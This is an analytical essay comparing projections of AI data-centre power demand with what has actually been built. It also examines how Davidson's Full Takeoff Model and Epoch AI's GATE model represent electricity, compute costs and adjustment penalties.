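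The newest projection is also among the highest. In Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that on current trends American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, and a single training run 10 GW.

### What companies have built

| | 2024 estimate for 2030 | Newer projections | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 6 GW needed, 8 GW available | EPRI: 4 to 16 GW in 2030; Ostrovsky: 10 GW | About 0.15 GW (Grok 3, early 2025) |
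| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: 9 GW in 2030 | 0.95 GW of computing equipment (September 2026) |
| Leading developer | About 10 GW | OpenAI's own forecast: just over 10 GW in 2027 | OpenAI 1.9 GW, Anthropic 1.4 GW (end of 2025) |
| All US AI data centres | 30 GW | EPRI: over 50 GW in 2030; Ostrovsky: 100 GW | Roughly 9 to 18 GW running (end of 2025) |
| All AI data centres worldwide | No estimate | Epoch AI: over 100 GW in 2030 | About 30 GW (end of 2025) |

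The largest site is Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its computing capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000. Cooling and other equipment typically add 10 to 30% to the power a site's computers use, so Colossus 2 probably needs 1.0 to 1.2 GW. One site has therefore reached the bottom of the 2024 range about four years early.

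According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site would reach 5 GW, the top of the range, in late 2028. Known plans suggest slower growth. Ostrovsky mentions a Meta data centre whose 1.7 GW first phase should open by early 2028. If nothing larger opens before it, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 19 months, and at that rate no site would reach 5 GW until 2030.

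The power capacity of whole companies has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) draws on figures that OpenAI disclosed for the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would match the 2024 estimate for the leading company three years early.

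Planned capacity can be far larger than what has been built, though. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, with six more American sites under construction.

Estimating the national total takes more inference. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 30 GW probably includes chips that weren't running yet. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were operating, because installation takes time. Dividing 30 GW by 16 million gives 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That seems too high, because Epoch AI allowed 1.7 kilowatts for an actual H100, and newer chips need less power for the same work. Dividing by 20 million gives a more believable 1.5 kilowatts.

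On that reading, 18 to 24 GW was in use. The American share could be half, as the white paper assumes, or three-quarters, as in the data that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* summarises. These shares give the table's range of 9 to 18 GW. The growth rates in the 2024 calculation imply about 10 GW at that date, so actual capacity was probably on that path or above it. The white paper's baseline of 5 GW looks too low.

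Chip sales suggest that demand will keep rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed by each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. In the 2024 supply estimate, the capacity of all American data centres grows 15% a year. These rates can't both continue for long unless AI displaces other uses, more of the chips go abroad, or supply grows faster than utilities expected in 2024.

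### How Epoch AI's view has changed

In spring 2025, Epoch AI's researchers still expected power to be the main difficulty. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, their supercomputer study found that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by the end of the decade. Later that year, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* still called power "a key constraint".

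The December 2025 opinion piece instead argued that shortages would cause delays of months. In July 2026, Ostrovsky answered "Probably" to the question of whether American power supply would keep up with data centres. He repeats the 2024 analysis's point that power is cheap compared with chips, and adds the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days.

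That example shows how fast a determined company can move, but 140 MW is only about a seventh of the electricity that the computers at Colossus 2 need. The turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply nearby. Regulators may not allow many companies to build that way.

Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but now expects it to come from limits on chip production and investment. OpenAI and Anthropic can expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't grow indefinitely. If together they had 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast chip companies can produce chips and investors can provide money.

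These later pieces use evidence from prices, available equipment and recent construction, and don't repeat the 2024 calculation with new inputs. The change in Epoch AI's ranking therefore rests on its researchers' judgement about how readily power supply responds to demand.

### What is holding up construction in 2026?

The grid is an obstacle in parts of the United States. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, doesn't expect to have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. Both shortfalls are relative to forecast demand, and some of the data centres in those forecasts may never open. But a grid operator that expects a shortfall has reason to connect large new customers slowly, so a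 forecast can delay a project even if it later proves too high.

Electricity prices have also risen since Epoch AI used flat prices as evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more than a year earlier. An independent market monitor, cited by Ostrovsky, attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the regional operator's forecasts and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, where demand from data centres is also growing. The increase shows that power has become scarcer or more expensive to secure in one region, but most of it has causes other than data centres.

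*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. The paper takes this as a premise, so it is more a sign of expert opinion than a test of it. In *Navigating US data center energy demand*, Levitt and Giuffre expect data centre growth to exceed what the grid can generate and transmit, but they don't conclude that the demand will go unmet. They expect customers to pay a premium for power they can get quickly without the grid, mainly from gas turbines.

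This matches what AI companies are doing. Ostrovsky says grid connections have been a bottleneck and companies have responded by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. The share of data centre electricity from nonrenewable sources rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026. A slow grid therefore seems to raise costs and pollution more than it reduces the number of chips running, at least at the present scale. Gas supply could become a problem later. Building abroad also carries risks. In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers thought the war in Iran could disrupt investment from the Gulf but probably wouldn't derail the expansion of computing.

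Chips are scarce too. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers still wanted more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, since it comes from proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. But the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which is hard to explain without a shortage.

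High rents for AI chips don't show whether chips or power are scarce, because a chip sitting in a warehouse reduces the usable supply as much as a chip that was never made. If power were the tighter limit, chips should sit waiting for electricity, and buyers should become less willing to pay for more of them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to put delivered hardware into service. By late 2025 it took weeks. This is only one company, but a worsening power shortage should have made the wait longer.

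Memory costs also suggest a limit on chip production. Memory, already a bottleneck in the 2024 analysis, now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But memory's share would also rise if designers put more of it in each chip, so this is only suggestive evidence of a shortage.

Finance, which was not among the four limits Epoch AI compared in 2024, may matter before 2030. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In a separate study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing becomes harder once the leading developers can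 no longer grow by taking a larger share of total AI compute. Chip performance per dollar is currently rising 1.49-fold a year, so fourfold annual growth in compute would then require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

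The evidence for 2026 therefore suggests that chips limit the industry as a whole at least as much as power does, though power is the tighter limit at some sites. This differs from the 2024 ranking, but that ranking was for the end of the decade, when power demand will be several times larger.

### The 2024 assumptions, checked one at a time

Several of Epoch's technical assumptions have held up well. Nvidia's B200 chip performs 62% more operations per joule than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That is a gain of 27% a year, close to the 28% Epoch assumed. Epoch also assumed that models would be trained with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek and Nvidia have both trained models at least partly this way. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, which supports the assumption that a training run can draw on power from more than one site, though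 the network Epoch described in 2024 would have spanned the whole country.

The assumptions about who uses the power have held up less well. Epoch AI based the leading company's one-third share of AI capacity on Google, which now holds only about a quarter of the chips, and Epoch guesses that Google's AI laboratory uses less than half of that. OpenAI uses 10 to 15% of the world's operating compute. Epoch also assumed that the leading company would devote 80% of its capacity to its largest training run. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky shows figures, including OpenAI, final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. *AI in 2030* puts a typical frontier run at only about 2.5% of installed AI capacity, compared with 26% in the 2024 estimate for 2030.

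The estimate of 8 GW for one run could still prove about right, because the errors offset each other. In 2024 it was 26% of a total of 30 GW. On Ostrovsky's figures, a 10 GW run would take 10% of 100 GW. The difference is large for a takeoff model, because Ostrovsky's figures leave 90 GW for experiments, serving models and other developers, while the 2024 figures leave only 22 GW.

Nobody yet knows whether a developer will be able to get 8 GW of power for one training run. Even the size of today's largest runs is uncertain, because Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models after early 2025. The 30 GW ceiling on American AI capacity will be tested much sooner. If capacity keeps doubling every year from the 9 to 18 GW running at the end of 2025, it will pass 30 GW by late 2027 at the latest.

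## How does the Full Takeoff Model deal with electricity?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, doesn't treat electricity as a separate input. It simulates the world economy, including chip research and spending on training runs, as AI takes over more of the work. When a reader asked online how he had handled constraints such as energy and semiconductor costs, Davidson replied that he hadn't modelled them, except as far as trends in FLOP per dollar already reflect them.

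### From biological anchors to a simulated economy

The model extends Bio Anchors, a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected when somebody could afford it. In her best-guess projection, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP.

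Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of training compute but replaced the steady trends with equations in which research spending drives progress and AI does a growing share of the research. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, these changes move the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043.

The model is built around three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the same inputs for all three: capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation, and total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given inputs. The functions' outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation is available in the next time step. Labour and productivity follow paths set outside the model. Larger training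 runs automate more tasks. This raises output and speeds up research, making even larger runs possible.

The functions have the CES form described earlier, applied to tasks. Suppose AI automates a share x of equally important tasks and people move to the rest. Output rises at least to 1/(1 − x) times its old level, because more people now work on each remaining task. If AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited, output would rise to:

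1 / (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 gives an exponent of 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by a factor of two to eight, depending on how many AIs are running.

Some tasks need machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. His full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP figure closer to fourfold. He chose a much larger figure for research because he thought billions of very fast digital minds could greatly accelerate it but couldn't increase the supply of goods nearly as much. In software research, the compute available for experiments takes the place of capital.

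### How the simulation crosses the gap

Davidson calls the distance to be covered the effective FLOP gap. His best guesses are that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10^36 FLOP for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and 10^32 for AI that can do 20% of them, which gives the gap of 10,000 mentioned earlier. The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and extrapolating far from that relationship suggests a gap of about 100. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would put it at nearly 100,000.

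Effective compute in the largest run is the product of four quantities, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. The table shows Davidson's estimates of these rates before AI speeds up the research.

| Quantity | Growth once investment accelerates | Effect on power demand |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years | None |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first | Depends on whether chips also do more per joule |
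| World spending on compute | Doubles about every 3 years | Adds chips that need power |
| Largest run's share of world compute | Triples each year until it reaches a cap | Moves power from other uses |

Effective compute in the largest run then grows about fivefold a year, slowing to 2.5-fold when the share reaches its cap.

Investment accelerates at what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments recognise AI's value. He places this at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, although a footnote gives 3%. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year instead of about 4%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that investors hadn't yet reacted this way when the report came out in January 2023. Spending has since risen towards $1 trillion a year, so at least part of the jump has happened.

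Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The *Description* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work, while Davidson's summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. These results are now out of date, since Davidson took the largest training run so far to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta later used for Llama 3.1. The results also depend heavily on Cotra's estimates of training requirements. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of about 10^36, the median takeoff falls to 1.7 years.

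Takeoffs shorter than a year come mostly from draws with a small gap and plenty of room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. These takeoffs are the least exposed to a power shortage because the chips already exist and have electricity. A developer would still have to gain control of the chips and connect them.

### Where electricity could be hiding

Electricity could in principle be part of the Full Takeoff Model's capital input, since power stations are a form of capital, but capital in this model doesn't limit how many chips can run. It limits how many goods the economy makes and how fast hardware research goes. Capital is also a single quantity, so in the model, spending on delivery vans relieves a capital shortage as much as spending on electrical transformers does.

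The price of compute is a better candidate for where the model accounts for electricity, and it is the one Davidson named. His full report uses a rental price of $1 an hour for an A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100, and rental prices have to cover the cost of a chip's electricity. A trend in rental prices therefore includes the cost of power, but only at past electricity prices and quantities.

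That becomes a problem late in the simulation. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years. One year before, it is 0.3 years, or about tenfold growth a year. Suppose that supplying power costs 40% as much as the chips, as Epoch AI expects for 2030, and that chips become ten times cheaper in a year while their energy efficiency improves by the usual 28%. The cost of a given amount of compute, measured in units of the old chip price, then changes as follows:

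before: 1 + 0.4 = 1.4

after: 0.1 + 0.4/1.28 ≈ 0.41

A dollar therefore buys 3.4 times as much compute instead of ten times, even with unlimited electricity at the old price. Automated chip research would probably improve energy efficiency faster than 28% a year, and if efficiency also rose tenfold, the full tenfold gain would return. But FLOP per dollar and FLOP per joule would have to rise together, and the published equations don't link them.

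The model's closest thing to a growth limit is its estimate that world spending on compute doubles every three years. Davidson based this on semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a chip factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. If FLOP per dollar also doubles every three years, the compute bought each year grows 1.6-fold. With efficiency improving 28% a year, the power needed by each year's new chips grows about 24%, which is within the 10 to 30% range that Epoch AI considers achievable for American data centre capacity. Before AI accelerates growth, then, the model requires little of the electricity supply, and much less than the 1.8-fold annual growth that recent chip sales imply. Once AI raises GDP growth in the simulation, spending on compute accelerates too, and the model has no limit on electricity supply to slow it.

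The model does limit hardware progress, with a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, smaller gains from research as chips approach that ceiling, and a delay of about a year between hardware research and new chips. Davidson explained that the year is an average over improvements that need new factories and improvements that don't. He agreed that the delay could be much longer if the companies that supply chip factories had to build factories too. After the delay, new chips take months or years to become a large part of the world's stock. By comparison, the average wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid was about five years.

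In a footnote to the full report, Davidson accepts that heavy demand could push chip prices back up and concludes that the supply of chips would be the "key bottleneck" on how many AIs can run. He hadn't analysed how large this effect might be. An electricity shortage would have the same effect if it came first.

### Working out the implied power

Davidson's summary reports training runs in effective FLOP, so estimating their power draw requires first removing the gains from better algorithms. In his best-guess scenario, AI can do all cognitive work by 2044 and takeoff lasts about five years, so takeoff begins around 2039. Algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years from 2020, which makes them about 200 times better by 2039. The run that produces AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10^32 effective FLOP, which divided by 200 is 5 × 10^29 physical FLOP.

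For energy efficiency, the calculation here starts from Epoch AI's figures for an H100 in 2024, including cooling and networking. With 8-bit numbers this is 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Improving by 28% a year, it reaches 4.8 × 10^13 in 2039 and 1.6 × 10^14 in 2044. With 40% utilisation and a six-month run:

5 × 10^29 / (4.8 × 10^13 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 W

That is 1.6 GW, only slightly more than the largest AI site probably draws today. The figure is low mainly because the run comes so late. The same physical run in 2030 would need about 15 GW, within the 2 to 45 GW that Sevilla et al. thought a network of American data centres could supply.

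The power needed at the end of takeoff depends on how much of the gap better algorithms cover. The last column of the table uses Davidson's estimate that the largest training run would take about 10% of the world's compute a few years after wake-up.

| Improvement in algorithms during takeoff | Physical FLOP in the final run | Power for the run | Power for all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (same pace as before) | 1.3 × 10^33 | 1,200 GW | 12,000 GW |
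| 100-fold | 5 × 10^31 | 50 GW | 500 GW |
| 1,000-fold | 5 × 10^30 | 5 GW | 50 GW |

In the first row, a single run would need two and a half times the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023. In the second, the run would need about a tenth of that 477 GW, but the world's computers together would need slightly more than all of it. The power in the third row would be fairly easy to supply by 2044.

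The simulation's own results point towards the lower rows. In the Monte Carlo analysis, the median doubling time for software falls from 2.4 years at five years before full automation to 0.2 years at one year before. At that rate, software would improve 32-fold in the final year. These medians don't describe the best-guess run, so they are only a rough guide.

At trend prices, the run in the first row would also exceed the model's spending limit. Starting from the A100's rental price, with FLOP per dollar doubling every three years, it would cost about $27 trillion in 2044. Davidson caps spending on a run at about 1% of world GDP, which would be around $2 trillion by then if the economy grew 3% a year. The run is therefore possible only if automated research makes chips more than ten times cheaper than they would be on that trend, and the power needed would then depend on whether the cheaper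 chips also use less energy.

All these figures would be lower with more energy-efficient chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts today's energy efficiency at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, six or seven times the value used here for 2025. Using that number would reduce the middle row to about 7 GW for the run and 75 GW for all compute. The published results are therefore compatible with both a takeoff that existing plans could nearly power and one that would need several times the world's present electricity supply.

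### What critics asked about physical limits

Critics have paid more attention to other weaknesses. An unsigned review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, lists several missing considerations, and energy isn't one of them. One of the reviewer's most serious objections is to Davidson's evidence for the effective FLOP gap. Some of this evidence, such as the link between brain size and IQ, can at best set a lower bound on the gap. The reviewer thinks Davidson should have given most weight to the largest of these lower bounds instead of averaging them.

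The reviewer also wanted Davidson to say early on that he represents a shortage of robots by giving capital a larger role in production. A modeller could represent a shortage of electricity in the same way, but this would slow the whole economy without limiting the number of chips in use.

The other point is about delays. Davidson partly accounts for slow deployment by assuming a smaller gap. The reviewer argued that this could give a similar takeoff time but a very different path, because growth can keep accelerating towards infinity only if the delay between a discovery and its use shrinks towards zero. Power projects strengthen this objection. New algorithms can run on existing machines within months, but the computing hardware in use can't keep doubling every few months if each expansion waits years for a grid connection.

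Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives physical reasons for a slower takeoff. Chip production is hard to expand because its supply chain is complex, and hardware may be approaching the limits of its current design. His personal estimates also allow for delays in using AI and in moving workers to new tasks, which generally lengthen takeoff by about 30%. But he also gives more weight to a sudden jump in ability, and his median remains three years.

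Another critic examined the code and found that the inputs interact in unexpected ways. The model calculates how hard each task is to automate from only two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap between it and the requirement for 20% automation. Raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold without changing the requirement for 20% makes the easiest tasks easier to automate. Investors then wake up about 2.5 years earlier, although the change adds no information about those tasks.

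The same critic objected to drawing conclusions by changing one input at a time, since a single cause may change several. A power shortage, for example, would raise the price of compute, slow the growth in the number of chips, and leave less compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Lowering only the growth of FLOP per dollar would miss part of the effect.

Davidson also acknowledged that he doesn't model why companies invest. Spending in the model rises at rates he chose, regardless of returns, so expensive electricity can't discourage companies from buying chips. He said Epoch AI was already working on a model in which investment depends on future profits.

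## How does the GATE model limit computation by energy?

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, in March 2025. Unlike the Full Takeoff Model, it includes an explicit limit on computation, based on how much energy computers could use without overheating the planet. That limit is far too high to represent a shortage of power stations. In the early years of a GATE run, a penalty for building hardware quickly holds back computing instead, and Epoch AI based that penalty on chip factories.

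### How GATE turns money into compute

In GATE, an imagined planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how to split compute between training and running finished models. As in the Full Takeoff Model, larger training runs automate more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, which is close to Davidson's estimate because both are based on Cotra's work.

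Q stands for the world's stock of computing hardware, in FLOP per year:

change in Q per year = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

I_q is the value of the new hardware in dollars, and H, which *GATE* calls "hardware efficiency", is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The last term accounts for the 30% of hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. None of the equations contains watts or FLOP per joule.

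Research depends on spending alone. If R is annual spending on hardware research, then

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

where θ, φ and λ are constants. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by about 10%. Software research follows an equation of the same form. Neither equation includes experiment compute, which means that a power shortage in GATE couldn't slow research by leaving researchers short of computers.

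### The ceiling on computation

Not all of the hardware is usable, because computers give off heat. The usable compute is

g(Q) = Q / (Q/C_L + 1)

where C_L is the most computation the planet could sustain in a year. If Q is much smaller than C_L, the denominator is close to 1 and nearly all the hardware is usable. If Q equals C_L, half of it is. The planner can keep building after that, but usable compute only creeps closer to C_L.

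The default value of C_L is the product of an efficiency and an amount of energy:

4 × 10^15 FLOP/J × 5 × 10^22 J/year = 2 × 10^38 FLOP/year

The efficiency is Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the best that CMOS, the transistor technology in today's chips, could ever achieve. It is nearly 7,000 times the efficiency of an H100, but this overstates the possible improvement because the estimate is for 4-bit numbers. At the H100's 16-bit precision, the limit would be about 500 times the H100's efficiency.

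The energy is 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth in a year. In its documentation, Epoch AI derives the same amount from the heat that Earth radiates into space, which roughly balances the incoming sunlight. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the limit is on how much extra heat the planet can shed. Under the radiation law Epoch AI uses, the surface would have to be about 0.7°C warmer to shed 1% more heat, ignoring knock-on effects on the climate.

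Users can set C_L anywhere from 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 FLOP per year. The low end combines a pessimistic estimate of chip efficiency with all the energy the world now uses, including fuel for transport and heating. The high end combines an optimistic estimate with the planet's entire energy budget.

### Testing the ceiling against real electricity

Suppose that every power station in the United States supplied nothing but H100-class computers. At the 2023 average of 477 GW, and with the 5.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule worked out earlier, they could perform

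4.77 × 10^11 W × 5.9 × 10^11 FLOP/J × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 9 × 10^30 FLOP per year

The share of compute lost to the ceiling is Q / (Q + C_L), or about four parts in a hundred million. At the lowest permitted value of C_L, it would be one part in ten thousand. AI could therefore use all of a country's electricity before the ceiling noticeably reduced compute.

Reaching the ceiling C_L with H100s would take about 3.4 × 10^26 joules a year, or 60 times the energy of the sunlight Earth intercepts. The ceiling therefore makes physical sense only with much more efficient chips. Even with chips at the efficiency limit, the ceiling would reduce compute by 1% only once computers used 5 × 10^20 joules a year, as much as the whole world uses today.

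GATE's ceiling can leave compute almost unchanged even when running that compute would take far more electricity than the world uses. By default, GATE assumes that an AI needs 10^24 effective FLOP a year to match one person at the hardest tasks, so matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take 3.6 × 10^33 a year. With today's algorithms and H100s, that would require about 190,000 GW, more than 50 times the world's average electricity demand, yet the ceiling would remove only 0.002% of the compute. The power figure is not a forecast, because better algorithms and chips could reduce it by several orders of magnitude. But GATE's result would be the same with or without those improvements in energy use.

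In principle, a user could make C_L represent a power limit by setting it much lower. For 100 GW of H100-class hardware, C_L would have to be 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP per year, about 1/46,000 of the lowest value in the documented range. But C_L is constant during a run, while a 100 GW limit would allow more computation every year as chips became more efficient. C_L would therefore have to rise with FLOP per joule, which GATE doesn't track.

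### Where the price of electricity appears

GATE uses an electricity price in one place, its limit on how cheap compute can become. Epoch AI multiplies 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule by 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar, which corresponds to electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. It rounds the product to 10^24 FLOP per dollar and spreads this over ten years, giving a maximum H of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar. H is about 10^18 today.

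Progress slows as H approaches the maximum. The equation for its growth includes a factor that starts at 1 and falls to zero:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

Epoch AI puts the current price of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price stayed there, the same method would give a maximum ten times lower. The difference has no effect at the start of a run, and by the time compute had become ten times cheaper, hardware progress would be at 75% of its unrestricted rate instead of 80%. A tenfold difference in electricity price therefore hardly changes the results for years.

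### The penalty for building quickly

Two other terms could stand in for scarce power. The more important is an adjustment cost, which makes hardware more expensive the faster the planner adds it. Economists use such costs to represent the extra expense of rushing an expansion. To obtain hardware worth I_q, the planner has to spend

I_Q = Q / (χ × a_Q × H) × [(1 + a_Q × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ sets how steeply the cost rises and has a default of 4. The timescale a_Q has a default of two years. The formula is easier to read with x for the hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The average price, relative to the price without any rush, is then

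[(1 + a_Q × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a_Q × x)

| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple, a_Q = 2 years (default) | Price multiple, a_Q = 4 years (top of range) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 39 |
| 200% | 39 | 205 |

The timescale comes from VerWey's survey of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent is Epoch AI's assumption and wasn't fitted to data. Epoch AI used the usual exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and a higher one, in the range of 3 to 5, for computing hardware, because chipmaking depends on specialised machines and materials. Neither the timescale nor the exponent is based on power stations, transformers or grid connections. A modeller considering those might have started from the five-year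 average wait to connect an American power plant, which is above the timescale's documented range of one to four years.

The default penalty looks too steep for recent growth. A planner who only replaces worn-out hardware buys an amount equal to 30% of the stock each year and pays 2.3 times the normal price. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, new hardware would cost more than ten times the normal price. Epoch AI based the normal price on what buyers were paying for H100s during this boom, so it already includes any premium they paid to expand quickly.

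An example in the documentation could also mislead users who are setting the timescale. It assumes a timescale of one year, an exponent of 2, and investment equal to the value of the existing stock, and gives the share lost to adjustment costs as about 70%. With those values, the equation gives a loss of about 27%. With the default values for computing hardware, the loss would be 63%.

### How much power the penalty saves

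The penalty greatly reduces how much electricity a GATE run would need, although it has nothing to do with electricity. Suppose the planner spends $11 trillion a year on hardware, or 10% of world output. Chips start at the H100's energy efficiency, and their performance per dollar and per joule each improve by about 28% a year. The initial stock of hardware is uncertain. GATE assumes that 10^28 FLOP per year is available for running AI, but it cites an estimate that all AI hardware could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP per year.

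After five years, the hardware would need roughly 60 GW from the lower starting point and 160 GW from the higher one. Without the penalty, the same spending would buy hardware needing about 1,600 GW, more than three times average US power generation. The penalty brings the power needed close to the 100 GW that Epoch AI's researchers think the United States could supply for AI by 2030. Adding an explicit power limit might therefore change the first few years of such a run less than one would expect from GATE's large budgets.

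The similarity is a coincidence, though, and wouldn't hold under other conditions. The penalty depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much electricity the new machines need. If chips became ten times more efficient, the planner could install ten times as much compute without using more electricity, but would pay the same penalty as if the chips had only become cheaper. Doubling a 50 GW computing industry also carries the same price multiple as doubling a 5,000 GW one, although the second would need more than the world's present electricity supply.

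The planner can also always pay to go faster. Doubling the first year's budget from $11 trillion to $22 trillion would add 20 to 25% more hardware. Under a hard cap on power, the extra money would add no usable compute, and under a growth limit, the planner would have to wait. The adjustment cost is therefore still a cost, but it rises so steeply that it behaves somewhat like a growth limit.

### A factor that nobody can make more of

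The other possible stand-in is in the equation for world output:

Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

T combines the work of people and AIs, K is ordinary capital, and A is productivity, which stays constant. F is something in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. The exponent μ sets how much F matters. Its default is zero, which removes F from the model, and users can raise it to 0.3. Epoch AI gives F a starting value of one trillion, but the choice doesn't matter because A is set to match today's world output.

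The fixed factor has its largest effect late in a run. Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand both labour and capital by investing. If μ is zero, multiplying both by 100 also multiplies output by 100, so growth can continue at a steady rate. If μ is 0.3, output rises only 25-fold, and each further expansion brings a smaller return.

This represents land better than electricity. People can build power stations, so the supply of power isn't fixed. Like capital in the Full Takeoff Model, F limits the output of goods and services without limiting how many chips can run. The equation also allows enough labour and capital to make up for any shortage of F, but extra chips can't make up for missing electricity.

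### What the model predicts

According to the announcement of *GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was announced. During automation, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Most of the investment comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner anticipates full automation and invests to reach it sooner.

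With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI. That is nearly $20 trillion a year, about 20 times actual spending, and Epoch AI calls it unrealistic. A podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, highlighted another default result, world economic growth of 23% in 2027.

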